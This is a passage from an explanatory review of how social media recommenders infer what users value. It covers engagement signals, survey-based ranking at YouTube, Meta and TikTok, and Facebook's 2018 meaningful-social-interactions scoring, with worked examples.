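People disagreed most about caring and humility, where an individual's rating differed from the average of the other raters by about 1.6 points. For personal security the difference was only 0.4, perhaps because raters seldom saw that value in any post and agreed on a rating of zero. The disagreement about caring is awkward for anyone who wants a kinder feed, since caring is among the first values they would choose.

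Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation, how strongly people held a value predicted how much of it they saw in posts. Republicans were also more likely than others to see certain values, such as humility and hedonism. Epstein and colleagues conclude that such ratings have no single correct answer. Their adjusted model changes the consensus prediction based on each person's answers to 25 calibration questions. This improved predictions more for men and for Republicans, which suggests that the consensus had represented their views less well.

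An adjusted model makes sense if people choose the values for their own feeds, because each person can get more of what they consider caring. It does not help a platform that wants to apply the same rule to everyone, for instance by giving extra reach to tolerant posts. The platform would have to choose one interpretation of tolerance, and someone whose post fell short of it might have thought the post was tolerant. A post can also express a value without serving it. A false cancer cure shared out of love for a sick friend expresses caring, but a recommender that promoted it for that reason would do harm.

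## Why do clicks and watch time misstate what people value?

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. A recommender that ranks items by predicted engagement relies on revealed preferences.

Engineers have good reasons to rely on behaviour. Behavioural data is plentiful, and it is harder for an ordinary user to fake than a survey answer, because watching a documentary takes much longer than claiming to like documentaries. (Operators of fake accounts can manufacture clicks, but that is a separate problem.) Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that what people say may not predict what they do, and that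 the survey itself can influence their answers.

Rankings based on behaviour also produce feeds that people use. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking algorithm with randomly chosen posts. People saw 27% less toxic content but used the app 35% less. If use reveals what people want, the ranked feed suited them better than the random one.

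### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, dispute the inference that people value what they consume. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

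Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as that self is still interested.
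- W is the value of whatever the user could have done instead in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

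expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and does not open the app. Higher moreishness therefore makes visits longer and less worthwhile, until the user quits. The table shows this with invented numbers, using v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
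|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would rate the third and fifth feeds almost equally, though the user gains 1 from one and 20 from the other. If it kept making the original feed more moreish, visits would grow longer until p passed about 0.91, when the user would suddenly leave for good, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

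Moreishness is not always harmful, because gripping items may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that v in the original feed rises by 0.4 times p. The net benefit then rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, before falling to 4.6 at p = 0.9. Visits keep getting longer as p rises, so every increase in p would look like an improvement in an A/B test that measured visit length, including those that reduce the net benefit.

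The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even if it gave up advertising. A browser add-on written by a charity would make the same mistake if it re-ranked posts using only the user's behaviour. But we can't tell from the model how often real feeds resemble the chips. Nobody observes p or q directly. The platform in the basic version sees only the length of visits, while real companies also record likes, complaints and many other data. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the user's real preferences are those of the reflective self. Someone who thinks impulses deserve some weight would calculate the benefit differently.

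### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to find out whether people want what an engagement-based ranking selects. They recruited 806 American users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological timeline for comparison. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. Some took part more than once, and the researchers count 1,730 completed surveys in the supplement to their 2023 preprint.

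The table gives the main differences between the two timelines in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological timelines vary from one user to another. "Out-group" means the political side someone opposes.

| Measure | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
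| Hostility in tweets towards the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of their out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Twitter's own A/B tests had already shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. The audit found that people only slightly preferred the tweets the ranking selected, and that they liked its selection of political tweets less than the chronological selection. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) separately found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets, so the result about content does not depend on a single sample.

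The stated preferences in the audit are less reflective than those of the model's second self. In a half-hour survey that paid $10, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them, not whether a month of use had been worthwhile. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole. Because the audit captured single moments, it cannot show whether the change in readers' feelings toward their opponents lasted.

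Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and political hostility than those in Twitter's ranking.

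Much of that improvement, however, came from showing readers less from the other side. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the timeline had fewer tweets from the reader's out-group. Hostility fell because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the out-group stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore give them a timeline that is more pleasant but also more one-sided.

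This result also complicates the idea that bias comes from impulse. Milli and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Political favouritism may be more deliberate than these other kinds. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility may be a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues did this, the timeline contained much less hostility, without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

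The simulation was exploratory and used few tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. But the platform would have to predict most people's answers, whereas Milli and colleagues already had them.

### Some actions reveal more than others

The audit compares whole timelines, so it can't show which kinds of engagement skew the ranking. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at likes, reposts and replies separately. In autumn 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, asked them about their values, and labelled the values in posts with the adjusted model from their earlier work on how people read posts.

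Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking amplified did not (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Reposts matched people's values best, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, followed by likes, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies hardly matched at all, at −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, though part of any such weight compensates for how rare replies are. They suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, and the ranking learns from these replies to show them more such posts.

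That loop is still a hypothesis, and Epstein and colleagues say that future work has to test the mechanism causally. The data on behaviour covers 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions (about 65) were replies. The study's figures for likes and reposts support the defenders of behavioural data, since people seem to use both to endorse what they care about.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

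If people respond to hostile posts they would rather not see, hiding those posts should reduce engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that tested this with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on desktop computers. Everyone installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group, removing any post, comment or reply that a classifier scored above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means that roughly three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. The platforms received no signal that anything was missing, and the recruitment materials did not mention toxicity.

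The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. A combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. What they wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

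Hiding toxic posts led these people to use the platforms less, so on a strict revealed-preference view it made them worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues disagree, because someone may dislike toxic posts and still be unable to resist opening the comments beneath them. To separate engagement from benefit, they ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing.

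The researchers then asked how much money people would need to read similar posts in a future task. They found some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it was unpleasant. They found no significant difference for a post with swearing, which people considered more entertaining than a similar post without swearing. The experiments provide good evidence that toxic posts attract engagement, but much weaker evidence that people are better off without them. The January 2025 abstract concluded that engagement and welfare do not necessarily go together. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised it in May 2026, they left out that conclusion and kept the finding that platforms face a trade-off between toxicity and engagement.

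Other changes to a feed may not involve the same trade-off. *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes an experiment based on the social network Bluesky. A chronological feed and a redesigned ranking both showed people less contentious content than an engagement-based ranking did, and people still had a positive experience. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that their alternative rankings reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

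### Inferring value from "see less often"

Since some actions are better evidence of value than others, a company could try to learn how much each one indicates instead of setting the weights by hand. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a way to do this, developed at Twitter, where Milli was an intern and Hardt a paid consultant. The researchers treat value as a hidden variable that is either present or absent for each user and tweet. To connect it to behaviour, they need one action whose meaning they are willing to assume, called an anchor. They chose a click on "See less often" and assumed that people almost never value the tweets they click it on.

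A simplified example with invented rates shows how the anchor helps even though users rarely click "See less often". Suppose that users value half of all tweets, which is the paper's starting assumption, and click the button on 0.5% of all tweets. If they click it only on tweets they do not value, they click it on 1% of those. Now suppose they click it on 0.4% of the tweets they open. Then they do not value 40% of those tweets, so an opened tweet has a 60% chance of being valuable. If they click it on only 0.05% of the tweets they retweet, they do not value 5% of those, so a retweeted tweet has a 95% chance of being valuable.

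The full method allows other actions to affect whether people click the button, and it rests on three assumptions. First, a button click must carry information about value whatever else the user did. Second, no other action may depend on the button click, which is reasonable if it is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet. Third, once a user has clicked the button, the actions that led to that click must provide no further information about value. The researchers also need to know how common those earlier actions are among valued and unvalued tweets. They estimate this by comparing recommendations that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, on the assumption that the algorithm's choices were more valuable. They warn that this estimate is rough, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will produce more of them whether or not its choices have more value.

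They applied the method to data from millions of Twitter users. It ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click. Epstein and colleagues later used surveys and a different method, and also found that reposts matched people's values better than replies did. The first method can also learn what combinations of actions mean, which a weighted sum of separate predictions cannot.

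However, the method's accuracy depends on the anchor. It would underestimate how often people regret a kind of post if the people who regret it rarely use the button. Few users touch such controls, and they may be least likely to dismiss tempting content. The method would treat someone who regrets an hour of videos but never clicked "See less often" as if they had enjoyed the hour.

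## Can survey answers replace engagement as the objective?

Many people never press "See less often", so a platform learns little about them from that button. It can reach some of them by surveying randomly chosen users about something they have just seen. These surveys can cover only a tiny share of what people watch, so the platform trains a survey-prediction model to estimate how any user would have answered about any item, and adds the estimates to the ranking score.

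### From a few answers to a ranking score

Meta uses survey answers to help rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company randomly picks some viewing sessions each day and asks users to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the user will do, along with data on the user's habits and the video. Meta then gives a modest boost to videos that the user would probably call a good match and moves unlikely matches down. The system therefore still uses behavioural data, and the survey answers help to show which patterns of behaviour go with a good opinion of a video.

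In the earlier example, the bus guide scored 0.225 and the accusation against the mayor scored 0.280. Suppose a model that predicts survey answers gives a 70% chance that the reader would call the guide worth their time, and a 40% chance for the accusation. The company adds this prediction to each score, multiplied by a weight that it has to choose, as it does for replies. With a weight of 0.1, the accusation still leads by 0.320 to 0.295. With a weight of 0.3, the guide leads by 0.435 to 0.400. The order changes at a weight of about 0.18.

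A company can also apply the extra term only when the predicted answer is fairly certain. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that adds a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a good answer is above 0.76 and subtracts a penalty if it is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the probability falls. The system makes no adjustment between the two thresholds.

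This caution makes sense because the predictions are weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since people tap at random or change their minds. A weak prediction can still improve the average feed over billions of views, but it will often be wrong about a particular person and post. Several platforms also found that the same model did better on some subjects than others (the example was cats and politics), so they might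 need to collect extra answers on the subjects where it did badly.

To find such weaknesses, a company has to keep comparing predictions with survey answers that were not used to train the model. YouTube holds back some survey responses for this purpose, as it explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021).

Survey answers are scarce even on an enormous platform. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Clicks and viewing times swamp the answers if a single model is trained on all the data, so Li and colleagues gave the answers their own small set of adjustable parameters. They also adapted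 direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses, to push the main ranking towards videos that users had called satisfying and away from those they had not. They report that satisfaction measures improved in A/B tests and that Kuaishou now uses the system.

As evidence that the questionnaire works, Li and colleagues show that people engage more than usual with videos they call satisfying and less than usual with the others. Some agreement of this kind is reassuring, but the survey is useful because answers and behaviour sometimes differ, as when someone watches a video to the end and regrets it.

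Whether a survey catches those cases depends partly on when it appears. Kuaishou asks only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it gets no opinions on videos that people skip immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked about skipped videos.

### When the people who answer are unusual

Even when a platform picks survey recipients at random, they choose whether to answer. Suppose a platform wants to know how satisfying people find prank videos and cooking videos. For each type, it surveys 5,000 frequent users and 5,000 occasional ones. If 4% of the frequent users and 1% of the occasional users answer, the platform receives 200 answers from frequent users and 50 from occasional users for each type.

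| Type of video | Frequent users satisfied | Occasional users satisfied | True average | Average of the answers received | Average after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks | 80% | 30% | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| Cooking | 60% | 70% | 65% | 62% | 65% |

The raw answers put pranks ahead, though the average user prefers cooking. A model that learned from these answers would promote pranks too widely, unless it had enough data to learn that the two groups differ. The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the probability that this kind of user would respond:

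corrected average = Σᵢ (answerᵢ / pᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / pᵢ)

Here answerᵢ is 1 for satisfied and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the response probability. Each frequent user's answer gets a weight of 1/0.04 = 25 and each occasional user's a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. For pranks, 160 satisfied frequent users and 15 satisfied occasional users give (160 × 25 + 15 × 100) / 10,000 = 55%, which is correct. However, the weighting makes the estimate noisier. If one more of the 50 occasional users had been satisfied, the corrected average would have risen by one percentage point.

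A real platform doesn't know the response probabilities, so it has to estimate them. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok trained a second model to predict who would submit a survey. One of its most important inputs was how many surveys the user had submitted before. They used its predictions to reweight the answers, then measured the chance that the survey model ranks a random "I don't like it" above a random other answer (0.5 would be guessing). This rose from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 in the quarter with the lowest predicted chance of responding. However, they could check the model on reluctant users only when those users had answered.

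Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 5,000 occasional users liked the pranks, and that 1.5% of them responded, against 0.875% of the rest. The platform would again receive 15 satisfied answers and 35 others. The corrected average would still be 55%, but the true figure would now be 50%, and the platform could not detect the error from its data. Meta also weights its Reels answers for nonresponse, and Bakhshi and colleagues balanced theirs by age, region, activity and time on the platform, but adjusting for known characteristics, however many, cannot rule out this problem.

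### Asking about a post, a month or a life

Questions about a single item are the easiest to use in ranking because each answer is tied to a particular user and post. Their wording has a large effect on the answers. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also tend to choose the top of any five-point scale. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" hardly distinguishes a decent post from an excellent one, which may be why YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

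Other surveys ask about recent experience. Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" measured the percentage of users who had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Outside the companies, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California runs the Neely Social Media Index, which asks American adults about their good and bad experiences on each platform over recent weeks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the centre's work has replicated several findings from company surveys, including that people have negative experiences with political content. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later used the index as an outcome in a field experiment.

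Survey questions about people's experiences over a week can pick up problems that automatic classifiers miss. For example, a classifier may not flag a message that the recipient, who knows the sender, experiences as harassment. The answers can also change when the ranking changes, most clearly when a platform lowers the ranking of posts that a classifier rates as likely to contain nudity and then asks people whether they have seen nudity. But an answer about a whole week can't be traced to particular posts, so these questions are more useful for comparing two versions of a feed than for scoring a post.

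Well-being scales, such as the 0-to-10 life satisfaction rating that governments use and the longer Warwick-Edinburgh scale, measure how people feel about life as a whole. They come closest to the research agenda's goal, but they are the hardest to connect to a ranking change. A user who sees 200 posts a day will have seen 6,000 in the month before answering. Health, work and family will usually have affected the answer more than any of those posts, and most of the posts would have appeared with or without the ranking change.

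Random assignment balances the other influences, but it does not make the effect any larger. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If answers on the 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a tenth of a point. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is:

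n ≈ 16 / d²

This gives 6,400 people per group for an effect of 0.05 and 160,000 for an effect of 0.01. If only 2% of users respond, the company has to ask 320,000 people in each group to detect even the larger effect. Yet a shift of 0.01 among a billion users could matter a great deal in total.

An average can also hide a concentrated effect. A 1% average change may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, possibly including the user with an eating disorder from the earlier example. Experiments on individuals also miss the effects of publishers adapting what they produce to a new ranking, because these reach users in both groups. A null result on well-being therefore does not show that a platform has no effect on it. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". It is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but quite difficult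 to increase general well-being.

### What platforms have done with the answers

YouTube turned to surveys after finding problems with both clicks and watch time. Recommending videos by clicks rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 the company added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also watch things they regret. In a 2021 post, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommender, says he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts how other viewers would have rated it.

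Valued watchtime did not replace ordinary watch time. Goodrow lists survey responses as one signal alongside clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube uses the surveys partly to interpret the other signals. If someone shares every video, including those they rate one star, YouTube gives less weight to that person's shares.

Google engineers described a ranking system with several competing objectives in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019). Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as the record of how YouTube incorporates predicted survey answers. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers to support its claim that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. Both accounts could be true, since a system can include satisfaction and still give it little weight, and YouTube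 has not published the weights. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a more recent system that still starts from predictions of behaviour such as clicks and watch time, and combines them into one score with long-term satisfaction as the goal.

YouTube also uses human evaluators to identify videos such as those claiming that the Earth is flat, and it ranks them lower even if viewers give them five stars. A satisfaction survey records only the viewer's opinion, although other people have a stake in what the viewer comes to believe.

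Facebook has tried several survey questions about individual posts, including whether a post was "worth your time", "inspirational" or "good for the world". In a 15-day test in 2020, it factored predicted answers to the "worth your time" question into its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Internal analysis found that posts with very high reach were more likely than the average post to be called bad for the world.

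Former employees say that Facebook chose that last question because the answers correlated with the company's other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision. In that case the users' answers are real, but the company chose the value first and then looked for a question to support it, so users are far from setting the objective.

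Meta's Reels model has the most detailed public results. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that users said matched their interests, up from 45.4%. Meta then ran A/B tests with more than 10 million users. The table compares the results of these tests with TikTok's results after Yu and colleagues' model went live and with those of Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test.

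| System | Question | Change in survey answers | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | Does the video match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| TikTok | Is the video suitable for TikTok? | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues' system at Meta | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | None reported | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" −2.6% |

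The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and only Bakhshi and colleagues give margins of error. The gain in sessions per user, for example, was 0.030% plus or minus 0.026, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The changes in survey ratings on Reels come from people's answers and not just from the model's predictions, so Meta did show people more of what they say matches their interests. This is only limited evidence that the videos are valuable to them, because someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully give a betting video five out of five for matching their interests.

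Bakhshi and colleagues chose their survey question by how well it predicted whether people came back. They asked three questions of separate samples in 18 countries and collected between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each. A model without survey data correctly predicted whether a user would return the next day in 78% of cases. Adding the answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%. Adding the answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%, and the answers about matching interests hardly helped either.

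They take this as evidence that the question about returning is the better one. It predicts retention better, but a person who can't put the app down might also answer "very likely". The result for "worth your time" could mean that it is a poor question, or equally that whether a video was worth someone's time has little to do with whether they open the app tomorrow, as critics of engagement suspect. A company that picks its survey questions by their effect on retention will discard the answers that don't track retention. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish any long-run value to users.

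### Does better content cost engagement?

Companies would have little reason to survey users if every improvement in quality lost users. Cunningham and colleagues start from strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. In a 2020 experiment, users who got a semi-chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the standard rankings also contained quality measures and many other terms.

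However, participants in the workshop also believed that adding quality measures often increases retention further, even though low-quality posts tend to attract more engagement. The gain in retention takes longer to appear. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, this group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years its overall activity was lower. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

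Platforms typically run an A/B test for one or two weeks before launching a change. Both companies would have made the wrong choice for retention if they had relied on such a test. But both cases concern quality ratings that are the same for every viewer. For survey answers, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. They had only private reports that some prediction models correlated with long-term retention and others did not. Meta's 2026 accounts provide some public evidence, over short periods.

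### Added to engagement

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of company objectives, from the top down: company-wide goals, such as revenue and the number of daily users; team goals for the next six to twelve months; the measures used to decide whether to launch a change; and the terms in the ranking formula. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok have all added survey answers to the ranking formula, always alongside predictions of behaviour. YouTube and Facebook have also used them to judge changes. The evidence does not show that survey answers have replaced commercial measures as company-wide goals. Meta reports that every use of the Reels model it deployed improved retention, and Yu and colleagues list an increase in daily users among the gains from their model. Neither account describes a company keeping a survey term that drove people away.

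The limits on replacing engagement with survey answers are partly technical. With one answer for every 10,000 views and a correlation of 0.2, a feed ranked only by predicted answers would rely heavily on guesses, most of them still derived from behaviour. Milli and colleagues' simulation on Twitter also suggests that such a feed might be more pleasant but more one-sided. Companies decide in private how much weight to give survey answers, and that choice is not technical.

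None of the accounts of survey-based ranking from YouTube, TikTok and Meta reports an effect on well-being. Cunningham and colleagues did find evidence about well-being from inside the companies, but it came out through leaks and concerns other changes. Instagram tested hiding like counts, which reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to see whether its new emphasis on "meaningful social interactions" had made them better off than a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. It found no difference in general well-being.

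## What happened when Facebook rebuilt its feed around meaningful social interactions?

Facebook (now Meta) tried to build well-being into its feed with the ranking change it evaluated in that 2018 survey. Outsiders know an unusual amount about the change because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, her lawyers used them in at least eight complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One alleged that Facebook had misled investors about the change.

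### The research and the announcement

In *Hard Questions*, published in December 2017, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) distinguished passive use of social media, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as writing to friends. They cited a University of Michigan experiment in which students told to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a worse mood than students told to post or talk to friends. In a study that Facebook ran with a Carnegie Mellon University researcher, users who more often exchanged comments, messages or timeline posts directly with others said they felt less depressed, less lonely and better supported. The link was stronger for exchanges with close friends, and broadcasting a status update to everyone was not enough for users to report feeling better.

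This supported the fairly narrow claim that contact with particular people one cares about may do some good. It did not show that just any click or comment would. In another study that Ginsberg and Burke cited, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) explained that the feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. The system would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends. His examples included a friend asking for advice, but also a news article that prompted lots of discussion. He promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told users he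 expected them to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

### From meaning to points

The data scientists had little more than a month to turn this idea into a number, according to an internal note described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about the form of the response, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The team also predicted how many more posts people would write if they received more feedback, using experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments.

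For the first half of 2018 the team settled on these weights:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the leaked documents, lists an event reply at 30 points instead of 15. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words), so an insult such as "You are a liar and a thief" would qualify. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

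As an example, suppose that only the neighbour's friends respond to the bus guide and only strangers respond to the stranger's accusation against the mayor. The counts are invented, and the example uses a multiplier of 1 for friends because the leaked figures do not include one.

| | Bus guide | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 40 (40 points) | 10 (10 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 4 "love" (20 points) | 30 "angry" (150 points) |
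| Reshares without text | 1 (5 points) | 20 (100 points) |
| Significant comments | 3 (90 points) | 25 (750 points) |
| Total | 155 | 1,010 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 155 | 303 |

The multiplier for strangers cuts the accusation's points by 70%, but the accusation still scores almost twice as much as the guide. Nine long comments would have been enough for it to outscore the guide. Facebook used these points to measure how much interaction posts had produced, and organised the feed to produce as much interaction as possible.

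### What the points rewarded

At first, the change did what Facebook's managers wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. Metz cites a later internal note that lists revenue and time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose during 2018. The two accounts disagree about time unless they refer to different measures. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

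Publishers also complained. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. That autumn its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told a Facebook official that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial reason to object, but in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. After checking 13 other publishers and domains, the researcher saw the same pattern well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a controversial subject could attract both.

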